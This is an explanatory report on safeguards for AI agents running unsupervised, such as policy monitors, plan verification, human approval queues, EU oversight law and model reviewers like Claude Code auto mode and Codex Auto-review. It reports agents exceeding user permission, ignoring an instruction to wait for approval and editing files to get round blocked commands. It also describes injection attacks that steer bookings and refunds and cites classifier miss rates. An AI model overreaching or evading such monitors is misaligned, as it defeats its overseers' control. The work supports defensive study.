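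About 84% of the attacks that got past Sapien on Toolathlon were of this kind, where the harm lay in the meaning of the content. In the other 16%, the model wrote a looser policy than it had to, often by naming a folder when the policy language let it name the exact file. The results for lists of permitted tools support this explanation. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, the figure for those lists fell by 54 percentage points between the two benchmarks, while Sapien's fell by 29, as one would expect if the Toolathlon attacks mostly misused tools that the task required.

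Agents completed slightly fewer tasks with the policies in place. On AgentDojo, they finished one to five fewer of the 97 tasks than they did without any policy. On the Toolathlon sample, they finished 43 of 80 runs with the policies and 45 without them. When Sapien blocked a call on the full Toolathlon suite, the agent found an acceptable alternative within one retry 84% of the time. The short tasks in AgentDojo left fewer alternatives, and 11 of the 20 runs with a blocked call failed.

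Delay is the larger drawback. Checking a call against rules in ordinary code took less than a millisecond, but writing the policy took an average of 148 seconds per Toolathlon task, and the average task time rose from 548 to 679 seconds. Two extra minutes matter little in an overnight job. On AgentDojo's short tasks, though, writing the policy took longer than the agent's work itself.

Sapien would help the shop less than these figures suggest. "Handle tonight's complaints" is a broad request, and Tiffany and colleagues warn that broad requests produce broad policies. The details of each refund come from the complaints, so a policy that used them to fill its gaps would let customers set the rules for their own refunds. The shop does better with fixed rules that take the card and the price from the shop's own records.

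### Rules about what influenced what

The order of calls doesn't always show whether one affected another, especially when several agents work at once. Palumbo and colleagues therefore built FORGE, a monitor whose rules can refer to what may have influenced an action. FORGE records each message, tool call and result as a point in a graph and draws an arrow from one to another if the first may have influenced the second. A model's output could depend on anything in its context, so FORGE draws an arrow to the output from every message the model received. Before an action runs, FORGE applies the rules to everything in the graph that leads to it.

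The rules are in Datalog, a language that researchers originally developed for querying databases. A Datalog rule states that its first line holds if all the conditions after it hold. The shop's card rule could look like this:

```
Deny(a) :-
    Refund(a), ForOrder(a, o), ToCard(a, c),
    not PaidWith(o, c).
```

An action doesn't run if the program can derive `Deny` for it. Rules can also refer to themselves, which the simpler languages don't allow. For example, a rule might mark as tainted any message that came from outside and anything that depends on something already tainted. The mark then follows the outside text through any number of summaries and handovers between agents. Datalog programs of this type always finish and give a single answer on a finite set of facts, so the monitor always reaches a decision.

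This matters for the shop's leak because the rule on lookups doesn't cover addresses already in the agent's context. If the agent has just replied to the lamp customer, the next customer can ask for that person's address and the agent can give it without a lookup. A FORGE rule could block any email influenced by the record of someone other than its recipient. But in one long session, the lamp customer's record may have influenced everything after it, and the rule would block harmless replies too. To avoid this, the shop again needs a fresh session for each complaint.

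Graph rules can also fix the weakness in the Strands rule, which lets an agent pass its tests, change a file and publish the untested version. Palumbo and colleagues used FORGE to let a coding agent publish code only if a passing security scan had followed every edit. An edit made after the scan has no arrow leading to a scan in the graph, so the agent has to scan again. In their demonstration, the agent wrote a search function that passed its unit tests but had a serious database vulnerability. FORGE blocked publication because the agent hadn't run the scanner. The agent then ran it, which revealed the flaw, and repaired the code.

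#### Comparison with information-flow control

Information-flow control is the stricter, traditional way to use such marks. Palumbo and colleagues used the policy of an earlier system, FIDES. The policy prohibits consequential actions once the agent's context contains untrusted content, and it prohibits sending confidential data to anyone not cleared to receive it. In the shop, every complaint is untrusted content, so this policy would block every refund the agent proposed after reading one.

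Their own provenance policy examines individual arguments. It checks whether the user requested this kind of effect and whether the target comes from the user's request or a trusted record. If the user asks the agent to delete the largest file, the monitor uses the file listing to find the largest and blocks the deletion of any other, no matter how much hostile text the agent has read beforehand.

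Palumbo and colleagues ran both policies in FORGE on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and repeated the whole benchmark five times. The table shows the results from runs in which the harness also repeated the user's request to the model after each batch of tool results.

| Control | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Mean time per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
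| Repeated request only | 14.1% | 83.7% | 72.5% | 5.93 s |
| List of permitted tools | 3.1% | 73.4% | 69.5% | 6.40 s |
| Information-flow control | 0.6% | 33.2% | 34.4% | 10.18 s |
| Provenance policy | 0.9% | 62.5% | 63.8% | 7.70 s |

The provenance policy was about as safe as information-flow control and let the agent complete nearly twice as many tasks. AgentDojo counts some attacks as successful even if the agent only attempts them. After Palumbo and colleagues removed the attempts that FORGE had blocked, 0.2–0.3% of attacks still counted as successful under either policy. All of these targeted the agent's final text, which FORGE doesn't check.

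Even so, under the provenance policy the agent completed about a quarter fewer tasks when it wasn't under attack. An operator might prefer the list of permitted tools, which let through about three attacks in a hundred but allowed the agent to complete more tasks. The choice depends on what a successful attack could do. These figures can't be compared with Sapien's, although both come from AgentDojo, because Palumbo and colleagues measured how often real attempts succeeded against a working agent, while Tiffany and colleagues measured what a completely captured agent could do.

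#### Customer service

FORGE did much better where the rules were specific to the job. Palumbo and colleagues translated the airline and retail policies of τ²-Bench, a successor to τ-bench, into several dozen Datalog rules each. They ran 164 tasks four times with each of three models, both with the rules enforced and with the same policy only in the agent's instructions. Enforcing the rules raised average task success from 74.7% to 81.5% for the airline and from 86.3% to 87.4% for the retailer. It increased mean running time by less than 7%, and the typical check took under a millisecond.

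The airline gain came from the combinations of task and model where FORGE blocked a call. Success on these rose from 38.6% to 69.7%, while success on the others stayed at 84.8%. When FORGE blocks a call, it returns an explanation, which agents often used to correct themselves. In the retail runs, 24 of the blocked calls tried to send a refund to the wrong place. The models, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, had been given the refund policy.

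Success scores alone would have hidden some violations. In 17 retail runs without enforcement, agents used product-information tools before the customer had logged in, which the policy prohibits. Thirteen of those runs received full marks because the benchmark's scores are based mainly on the final state of the database.

### Checking a plan before the work starts

A monitor that checks calls one at a time can leave an agent stuck partway through a task. An airline agent might cancel a booking within the rules and only then find that the refund it promised isn't allowed. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to prevent this by checking the whole plan in advance.

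Soteria has the agent write its plan as a set of steps with explicit conditions for moving between them. An automated verifier then checks every path through the plan. In one of the paper's examples, a plan to cancel a flight booking looks up the booking, works out how long ago the customer made it, and cancels if that was within 24 hours. The policy also requires a check that the customer hasn't already flown any part of the trip. The plan omits this check, so the verifier rejects it before the agent calls any tools, and the agent has to repair it.

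The refund rule in Soteria requires every refund to follow a lookup of the same reservation, and the refund amount to be derived from that lookup's result. An agent that invents a plausible amount breaks this rule even if the amount is below the ceiling.

The verifier also tests whether the plan can get stuck at a step with no permitted way forward. This provides some of the liveness that a monitor can't, but only for the plan. The agent can still depart from the plan in the normal mode, so Soteria also runs a monitor. When the monitor blocks a call, Soteria uses the plan to suggest another route. If the verifier can't approve a complete plan after several attempts, the agent starts work with a partly verified one and relies on the monitor for the rest.

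On 207 tasks with four models, He and colleagues found no violations with Soteria, while the best of the other methods reached 93% conformance. Soteria also completed 1.7 times as many tasks on average as the best alternative, with gains of 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points depending on the model and benchmark. However, people first have to check the rules and tool descriptions that a model drafts for each type of work. That work is easier to justify for a refund desk that runs every night than for a job that runs once.

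### What every guarantee assumes

Palumbo and colleagues state that FORGE prevents every action its policy denies, provided that all relevant actions pass through the monitor and the facts the monitor receives are true. The guarantee is worth having only if the policy also expresses what the operator meant. The other systems depend on the same three conditions.

FORGE covers only calls made through the agent frameworks and web libraries that its developers have connected to it, so code that opens a network connection another way bypasses it. Monitors have the same trouble with scripts that command filters do, so Tiffany and colleagues blocked the Python tool on Toolathlon. They say monitors work best with narrow tools. A coding agent can't work with only narrow tools, so its operator needs to back up the rules with the operating system's limits.

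The monitor needs accurate facts, including the order record, the customer's identity and the history of earlier calls. Sapien assumes that tools behave as documented, and Agent-C's card rule is only as reliable as the payment records it uses. The facts must also still be true when the action takes effect. If the shop has paid out $1,900 and two agents each propose a $64 refund at the same moment, a monitor that checks both against the old total will approve both, bringing the night's total to $2,028. To prevent this, the monitor has to check the total and update it in a single step.

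Wu and colleagues tested a similar safeguard for approvals. Their prototype turns each approval into a single-use permission for one exact action. In each of 100 trials, 32 processes tried to use the same permission at once, and exactly one succeeded. They caution that an approval doesn't establish that the evidence was true or that the request reflected what the person wanted.

One of FORGE's few real failures on AgentDojo came from a gap in its policy. A user asked the agent to find the highest-rated hotel in Paris below a certain price. An injected instruction told it to reserve the most expensive hotel there for the same dates. The hotel was in the trusted catalogue and the user had asked for a reservation, so both checks passed. No rule compared the price with the user's limit. When the request wasn't repeated to keep the agent on course, FORGE allowed the booking in a handful of runs.

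## The case for a person who approves or watches

FORGE allowed the expensive hotel because nobody had written a rule comparing its price with the user's limit. The user had asked for a good hotel below a certain price, so if she had been asked to confirm the most expensive hotel in Paris, she would probably have seen at once that it was wrong, without needing a rule.

People know more about what they want than they write down, and often discover a preference only when they see a proposal that goes against it. The shop's owner never told her agent not to refund parcels that customers mention in passing. If the harness shows her the $95 refund next to the customer's message, she can see that he wanted his money back for the lamp and was only complaining about the late parcel.

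A person can also recognise a situation that no one wrote a rule for. Suppose 15 customers complain in one night about the same lamp, and several say it smoked. The agent refunds each customer correctly and within its limits. The owner would see a fire hazard, stop selling the lamp and warn earlier buyers. The agent didn't propose either step, so a monitor that only allows or blocks its proposals couldn't have made them happen.

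A person who approves an action can also be held responsible for it. The shop's owner can grant a refund outside her own policy because the money is hers. If an employee approves a bad refund, she can ask him why, train him or give the job to someone else. A model can output reasons too, but nobody can hold it responsible. This argument assumes that the employee had the facts, the time and the authority to refuse, since without them his approval mainly gives the shop someone to blame.

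### Forms of supervision

A person can supervise an agent before, during or after its work. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) survey the options in a companion report to the Singapore Consensus, a statement of AI safety research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. They consider it impossible for people to approve every action as agents take on longer and more complex work, and they describe approval at checkpoints, live monitoring and batch review as tools that an operator can combine. The table lists the main forms of supervision and how well each works at night.

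| Form | What it requires | When the person can intervene | At night, with nobody at the screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving every action | Time and facts for each prompt | Before each action | The agent stops at its first call |
| Approving a plan | A specific plan, and software that keeps the agent to it | Before the work starts | Works if the plan covers what comes up |
| Watching live | Constant attention and a reliable way to stop the agent | During the work | Fails |
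| Being on call | An alert for the right events and a fast way to stop the agent | After the alert | Works if the person responds in time |
| Deciding held actions later | A queue, and the facts behind each action | Before each held action | Works for actions that can wait |
| Reviewing afterwards | A complete log and a way to undo actions | After the action | Works for actions that someone can undo |

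Approving a plan works well when the details of a task are known in advance, such as moving a database on Saturday night. The shop's owner can't approve a useful plan at bedtime because most of the night's complaints haven't arrived yet. A plan like "Refund customers whose goods arrived broken" would leave the agent to decide who qualifies in every case.

Some products require live supervision for sensitive work. Bengio and colleagues describe a "watch mode" in Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, that required users to actively supervise it on sites such as email. But watching is useful only if the person can stop the agent, and Summer Yue couldn't do that from her phone. The companion report recommends building stop controls outside the agent's reasoning loop, where the agent can't tamper with them. It also cites guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a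 government agency, that applies the same principle to OpenClaw.

Someone on call needs more choices than leaving the agent running or shutting it down. AGENTSAFE, an IBM framework that the companion report describes, first slows the agent's tool calls, then isolates sensitive resources, and shuts the agent down only in critical cases. If an alert woke the shop's owner at 3 a.m., she could suspend refunds and let the agent keep answering questions about deliveries. The alert still has to fire on the right event, and an agent that issues several refunds a minute can issue many more before she responds.

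How useful it is to review an agent's actions afterwards depends on how much the reviewer can still undo. According to Bengio and colleagues, Google Cloud recommends grouping an agent's actions so that someone can reverse each group as a unit. That would help with a batch of changed order records, but not with sent emails.

### Holding an action until someone can decide

Critics of human supervision object that an absent person can't supervise an agent. They are right about live watching at three in the morning. An approval prompt on a sleeping owner's phone doesn't help either if the harness continues without an answer.

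Supporters reply that the person and the agent don't have to work at the same time. The harness can hold selected actions until someone is available to decide, while the agent continues with other work. The hold is itself an enforced limit, unlike Yue's instruction to wait for her approval.

AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* explains how to build such a queue. When the agent proposes an action that needs approval, the workflow pauses and issues a token that identifies the paused step. The software stores the facts behind the decision, then sends the token to a separate approval application and notifies the reviewer, who reads the facts there and approves or refuses. The application, which holds the necessary credentials, returns the reviewer's answer with the token, and the workflow resumes or follows the steps for a refusal. A log records who decided, when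 and on what.

AWS wants the reviewer to see the proposed action, the data behind it, its possible consequences and the agent's reasoning. The reasoning deserves the least trust of these. Bengio and colleagues cite Anthropic research that found a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer. The agent may also have based its account of events on a dishonest complaint. Before approving a refund, the owner needs to see the customer's own message and the order record, taken directly from the shop's systems.

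The queue also needs a rule for when nobody answers. After a set time, the software can notify a second reviewer, pass the request to a manager or fall back on a safe default, which AWS says is typically to block the action. For overnight jobs, the time limit needs to last until morning. If it is 15 minutes, a refund request held at 3 a.m. expires before the owner wakes, and the customer is refused without anyone reviewing the request.

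Holding every tool call for approval would defeat the purpose of running the agent at night. Suppose 40 complaints arrive and each takes four calls. The owner would face 160 prompts, and she couldn't clear them in one sitting because the agent can't propose a refund until she has let it look up the order. If the harness holds only refunds above $50, and eight of the complaints call for refunds that large, she has eight decisions to make in the morning.

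Waiting for approval causes problems besides the delay to the customer. The agent can't truthfully email a customer that the money is on its way while the refund is in the queue, so either the harness has to hold that email too or the agent has to write a different one. The facts may also change during the wait. By seven the customer may have recovered the money through his bank, so the harness should check the order and the limits again when the owner approves. On one AWS service, the session also ends after 15 minutes if waiting for a reviewer stops the agent from answering the platform's routine checks that it is still working.

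Some actions can't wait. If a server is running out of disk space, blocking the fix until morning is not a safe default. The operator has to either authorise a limited response in advance, such as deleting temporary files, or pay someone to be on call.

### Which actions to reserve for a person

Current guidance selects actions for approval by how much harm they could do and whether anyone could reverse them. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* has three tiers:

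- Autonomous actions are low-risk and reversible, and the agent takes them alone.
- Notify actions carry medium risk. They go ahead, but the operator is made aware of them.
- Approve actions are high-risk or irreversible, and a person must explicitly allow them first.

The middle tier works differently at night. An owner who reads a 3 a.m. notification at 7 a.m. learns about the action only after it has happened, so an operator should put an action in this tier only if she could still repair the damage after waking.

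AWS recommends writing the tiers as rules in Cedar, its policy language, and enforcing them before the agent acts. In its security guidance, AWS warns against letting a model classify requests if it reads the same untrusted content as the agent, since an attacker's text could cause it to rate a dangerous request as low-risk. Ordinary code should make the final decision. Automatic filters should also remove clear violations before they reach the queue, so that the shop's owner doesn't have to review a $900 refund to a stranger's card that the harness can refuse outright.

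The two AWS documents differ on what an agent may do without approval. The three tiers let it make low-risk, reversible changes alone. The security guidance suggests a stricter baseline, in which the agent needs approval for anything except reading. Low-risk changes need one reviewer, and payments, deletions and messages to outsiders need stricter approval. Under that baseline, the shop's agent could look up orders and prepare work for the owner all night, but every refund and reply would wait until morning. That may be a sensible way to run a new agent, though it gives up most of the benefit of working overnight.

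AWS suggests standing approvals, in which a reviewer approves a pattern once and later actions that match it go ahead without another review. Each approval should cover a specific command, resource or form of argument, and the reviewer should be able to revoke it. The riskiest actions should either not qualify or need fresh confirmation at intervals. AWS advises against approving every future use of a tool, because that removes human oversight from a whole class of actions.

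AWS acknowledges that with a standing approval, the person makes the judgement when granting the approval rather than when the agent acts. Once the owner has approved all refunds up to $100 to the card that paid for the order, her approval has the same effect as the shop's two action rules. She no longer judges whether any particular refund makes sense, which was the reason for involving her.

The Singapore companion report also ties approval to risk and reversibility, and adds the sensitivity of the action. It cites IMDA's framework, which calls for human approval of high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, outlier behaviour and anything beyond boundaries the user has set. Outlier behaviour is the useful addition for the shop, because fifteen refunds for the same lamp in one night would be unusual even though each was small. A rule that held the next refund for approval could alert the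 owner to the smoking lamps. She would need to have thought of counting refunds by product, but she would not need to have foreseen a fire risk.

One reason to have people review fewer decisions is approval fatigue, in which users get so used to prompts that they approve them without scrutiny. Bengio and colleagues report that both Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity named it as a core weakness in submissions to the US government. The companion report therefore favours graduated autonomy, where operators relax approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. But the agent's record has to come from cases like those it will handle with less approval. A thousand correct refunds for broken lamps are little evidence of how it will handle a customer who says a lamp burned his hand.

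### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight for high-risk systems, and whether a system is high-risk depends on what it is for. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the Act covers agents as AI systems rather than as a separate legal category, and that the additional duties apply only to high-risk agents. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, classify an agent that screens job applications as high-risk. They do not classify customer-service agents that pay refunds or agents that write code as high-risk by default, although a service agent becomes high-risk if it feeds into certain credit or insurance decisions.

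A high-risk AI system is still high-risk when a person reviews its decisions. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that the Commission's draft guidelines are explicit on this, because a human reviewer doesn't change the system's purpose. For example, an employer's hiring agent is still high-risk even if recruiters approve every rejection.

Article 14 sets out what oversight must make possible. According to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively "during the period in which they are in use". As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

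- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state.

The text requires measures that match the system's risks, autonomy and context, but it doesn't require a person to approve each action. It specifically requires prior confirmation only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before the deployer (the organisation using the system) acts on it, with exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

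The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists deployers' own duties, which include assigning oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, monitoring the system, and keeping its logs for at least six months. A night guard who receives the agent's alerts but has no power to stop it would not meet the requirement for authority.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them, as the National Law Review reports. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for those uses and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into regulated products.

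How Article 14 will apply to an agent that runs overnight is unsettled, and the Commission calls its thinking on agents preliminary. The article's wording doesn't require anyone to watch a screen all night, but an employer whose agent sends rejections from midnight to seven, with nobody able to stop it, would struggle to show that people could oversee it effectively while it was in use. Holding the rejections for a recruiter to review would be easier to defend.

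The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them (GDPR.eu, *Art. 22 GDPR Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*). Exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* adds that these exceptions must come with suitable safeguards, which may include a right to human intervention.

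A $64 refund probably doesn't affect anyone that significantly, but losing a job opportunity could. Nannini and colleagues list Article 22 among the rules that recruitment agents trigger. The European Commission proposed changing the article in November 2025. EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, wrote in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that an early draft from the member states appeared to drop the change. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that the member states have since agreed their negotiating position, but talks can't begin until the European Parliament has agreed its own. Article 22 stays in force in its current form meanwhile.

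An employer could let the agent read applications overnight, draft the rejections and hold them until a recruiter arrives to review them. She would need the applications themselves, the power to overrule the agent and enough time to do so. If she approved 40 rejections in a minute without opening any of them, a candidate could reasonably argue that the software had made the decision.

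## The case for a second model as reviewer

Supporters of model reviewers want a second model to replace people who approve prompts without reading them. A model is available at any hour and doesn't tire. In a trial described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers caught fewer dangerous commands as their sessions went on, while the model reviewer's performance stayed constant.

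A model reviewer can also compare an action with what the user asked for. Someone at Anthropic asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to use a cloud role with full administrative control. The reviewer blocked the action because the user had asked only for read access. A fixed rule against that role would also block an administrator who needed it for another task.

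### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

Auto mode is the setting in which Claude Code sends actions to a model reviewer, which Anthropic calls the classifier, instead of prompting the user. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, each action goes through a fixed order of checks:

1. Claude Code applies the operator's permission rules. A deny rule blocks a matching action, and an allow rule usually lets it run. Auto mode suspends very broad allow rules, such as one for all Python commands, because they would let almost anything skip the classifier.
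2. Claude Code allows actions that only read, and edits to most files in the working directory.
3. The classifier reviews nearly everything else, mainly shell commands and network requests.
4. If the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and can look for a safer way to continue.

The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and most of the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its calls. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives a reason for each omission. An agent might claim that the user had implicitly approved a deletion, and the classifier might accept the claim. Tool results can contain text written by strangers, so withholding them keeps injected instructions from reaching the classifier directly. A separate program scans the results and warns the agent about suspicious content.

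This protection also hides relevant facts from the reviewer. In the shop example, a reviewer built this way would see the owner's instruction to refund broken goods and the agent's call for a $95 refund, but not the customer's message, which reached the agent as a tool result. It therefore couldn't tell that the customer had mentioned the late parcel only in passing.

The review has two stages. A fast filter first makes a yes-or-no decision, with a bias towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model reasons through the case and makes the final decision.

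### Soft and hard denials

The classifier's rules are written in ordinary prose. Anthropic divides the prohibitions into soft denials, which a user can override by naming the exact action, and hard denials, which apply whatever the user says. For example, "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite a branch's history, but a direct request to overwrite it does. The built-in hard denial prohibits sending private data to outsiders.

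A hard denial works only if the classifier recognises that an action falls under it. For actions that must never run, Anthropic tells operators to write a deny rule in the permission settings, which Claude Code applies before it runs the classifier.

The classifier also treats a boundary the user sets in the conversation, such as "wait until I review before deploying", as a reason to block. That could have helped Summer Yue, whose agent ignored the same kind of instruction. But the classifier rereads the conversation for each check, so it can lose the boundary if compaction removes the message that set it.

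### Repeated blocks when nobody is there

If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve actions. In an overnight run, there is usually no one to ask. Anthropic's engineering account said Claude Code would terminate such a run, but the current product documentation says that in a non-interactive run with no way to answer prompts, the blocked action doesn't run and Claude keeps working.

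The agent can therefore keep proposing actions until morning, and the classifier could miss any dangerous one. If it misses 17% of dangerous actions and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 43% after three attempts and 84% after ten. Real attempts often resemble one another, so these figures only illustrate why a limit on denials matters. An operator could add one with a script that counts denials and ends the process at the limit.

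The operator also has to select auto mode for these runs. In recent versions, they start by default in manual mode, which refuses any action that needs approval unless a rule or another program approves it. In auto mode, Claude Code blocks an action if the classifier returns no usable verdict.

### Codex reviews requests to leave the sandbox

OpenAI gives its reviewer, Auto-review, a narrower job. Codex works inside a sandbox, and Auto-review checks only actions that need approval, mostly because they would cross the sandbox's boundary. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. The sandbox contained 9,280 of them, and the reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. The agent found a safer alternative after four of the denials and stopped to ask the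 user after the other three.

According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer can see tool results and make its own read-only checks. Such a reviewer could read the shop customer's message and notice that he hadn't asked for the $95. But a dishonest customer could write a message to influence the reviewer. In their own adversarial tests, Trębacz and colleagues found cases where someone could mislead Auto-review into approving a command.

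Codex interrupts the agent's turn after three denials in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. Overnight, this may stop the work until someone returns, but it keeps the agent from making more requests. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, reports that in the July version, Auto-review also blocks a request if the review times out or returns a malformed answer. If an operator configures Codex never to ask for approval, Auto-review doesn't run, because it only answers requests that would otherwise go to a person.

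### What the companies' tests found

Both companies have published miss rates from their own tests.

| Reviewer | Dangerous actions tested | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode | 52 real cases of overreach | 17% |
| Auto mode | 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 5.7% |
| Auto-review | Synthetic overreach | 9.7% |
| Auto-review | Synthetic prompt injection, three categories | 0.7% |
| Auto-review | Synthetic prompt injection, all categories | 9.8% |

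The rows can't be used to rank the two products, because the companies used different cases. Trębacz and colleagues say that most of the additional misses in the last row were actions too minor to block. The 17% is the most relevant figure for an ordinary overnight job because it comes from real overreach, but it represents only about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

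In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user might have said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) without giving the agent permission to overwrite the PR's history. The main advantage of a model reviewer is that it can judge intent, so these errors are a serious weakness.

Anthropic could have made the reviewer stricter. The fast filter alone missed 6.6% of real overreach but blocked 8.5% of ordinary tool calls. Adding the second stage cut wrongful blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. An operator whose agent could do serious damage overnight might prefer the stricter setting, even if it left more work unfinished.

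Anthropic also ran a two-week pilot with Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, which inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo shared some successful attacks, and Anthropic used them to strengthen the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment. Apollo then used a separate set that Anthropic hadn't seen. The classifier caught about half the attacks it had previously missed, though it now missed about 2% of those it had caught before. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic cautions that this doesn't estimate the miss rate in real use, since the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted.

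Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each in a prompt-injection test commissioned by Anthropic. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Without auto mode, these models still resisted nearly every attack, with an average of 0.09% succeeding, so the test provides little evidence of how much the reviewer added.

The results for Codex are more informative on that point. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review, so the sandbox and reviewer together stopped about seven in ten of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. The attacks were optimised against an older Claude model, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results. Responding to the 720 attempts, Simon Willison wrote that he would love to believe Anthropic had solved the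 problem but wanted more independent confirmation (Willison, 2026).

### Independent tests

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on cases where the limits of the user's permission were hard to judge. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 requests for routine server work, such as cancelling old jobs when other people's jobs have similar names. The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them exceeded the user's permission. Auto mode allowed 115 of those 142, or 81%.

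Many of these actions never reached the classifier, which was part of the problem. When the usual command was unavailable, the agent often edited a project file that recorded the jobs or stored data, and edits in the working directory skip the classifier. Among the actions it did review, the classifier still allowed 64 of 91 unauthorised ones (70%) and blocked 22 of 69 authorised ones (32%).

Ji and colleagues warn against comparing these results with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets close together. They tested the April 2026 version of the classifier with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Anthropic has changed the classifier since. Still, the results fit the classifier's design, because it would often have needed the tool results that Anthropic withholds from it to tell whose job the agent was cancelling. A rule that checked the job's owner could have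 settled such cases without judging intent.

A command can also do harm that isn't visible in its text. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command to clear old build files and recompile a program. In one project it deletes only those files, but in another a script makes the same command delete the source code. On 102 tasks with harm hidden this way, the agent caused harm in 62.7% with auto mode and 71.6% with no approval. The two runs used different harnesses, and the classifier ran on an OpenAI model, so these figures don't measure auto mode as Anthropic normally supplies it.

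The researchers' own system, Caper, runs the command in an isolated copy of the workspace and gives a reviewer model a report of what changed. If the reviewer rejects the changes, Caper discards them. Replacing auto mode's classifier in Claude Code with Caper, while keeping the same agent and reviewer model, lowered the harm rate to 6.9%. The approach works only for changes to local files.

In *Ajar*, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured how many unnecessary actions a control would allow if the agent proposed them. They generated tool calls that AgentDojo's tasks didn't need and gave more weight to the harmful ones. Auto mode allowed 30% of the weighted total, compared with 8–13% for four other systems, including Progent. A simple list of the tools each task required would have allowed 36%. The comparison is approximate because auto mode's score covers only calls that its agent was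 willing to make.

In return, auto mode refused fewer legitimate calls, between four and eight of 316, while Progent refused 42 of the same calls. Task completion fell by 3.4 percentage points with auto mode. Progent caused no overall loss in task completion in its own runs, despite refusing more calls, because agents can often finish a task another way.

Reviewing actions is also different from checking whether the agent's work is correct. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested ten models as reviewers of finished code from other models. The lenient reviewers accepted 77–95% of the wrong implementations, while the strict ones rejected 41–58% of the correct ones. A model reviewer might stop an agent from deleting a database, but an operator can't rely on it to find a mistake in code the agent was allowed to write.

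### Between a rule and a person

Like a rule, a model reviewer can work all night, and like a person, it can respond to situations that nobody described in advance. But its mistakes are hard to predict. Unlike the shop's $100 limit, it might allow one refund and block another because of how someone worded a message. Anthropic says auto mode "does not guarantee safety", and OpenAI says Auto-review isn't a deterministic security guarantee. Trębacz and colleagues add that it shouldn't count as protection against a model that strategically hides its intentions.

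Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. To follow that advice in an overnight job, an operator can block deployment with a deny rule and have the agent leave its proposed changes for the morning. Similarly, research agents at Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, work overnight in auto mode, and people review the finished code changes when they return.

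## Whether people catch the dangerous action

Leaving high-stakes changes for a person, such as the shop's owner with her morning queue of refunds, is safe only if that person notices when something is wrong. Researchers and companies tested how well people do this in 2026, and the results varied widely. People stopped about one dangerous action in seven in one experiment and, under the best conditions, about three in four in another. Much of the difference seems to depend on how many requests they had to answer and what information each request included.

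### One dangerous command among routine prompts

The largest experiment, which Anthropic described in August 2026, had 1,053 paid testers. A research vendor hired them for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the vendor was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

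The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode's model reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also counted the commands on which the testers and the reviewer disagreed. The other two numbers in this table come from subtraction.

| | Model reviewer blocked | Model reviewer allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

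If every command had needed approval from both a tester and the model reviewer, the two together would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the model reviewer alone. The testers blocked about 5% of the commands that the model reviewer missed, compared with 15% of those it caught. Six cases are too few for a precise estimate, but they give little reason to think a person will catch what the model lets through. Willison pointed out that 11% of the commands would still have passed auto mode.

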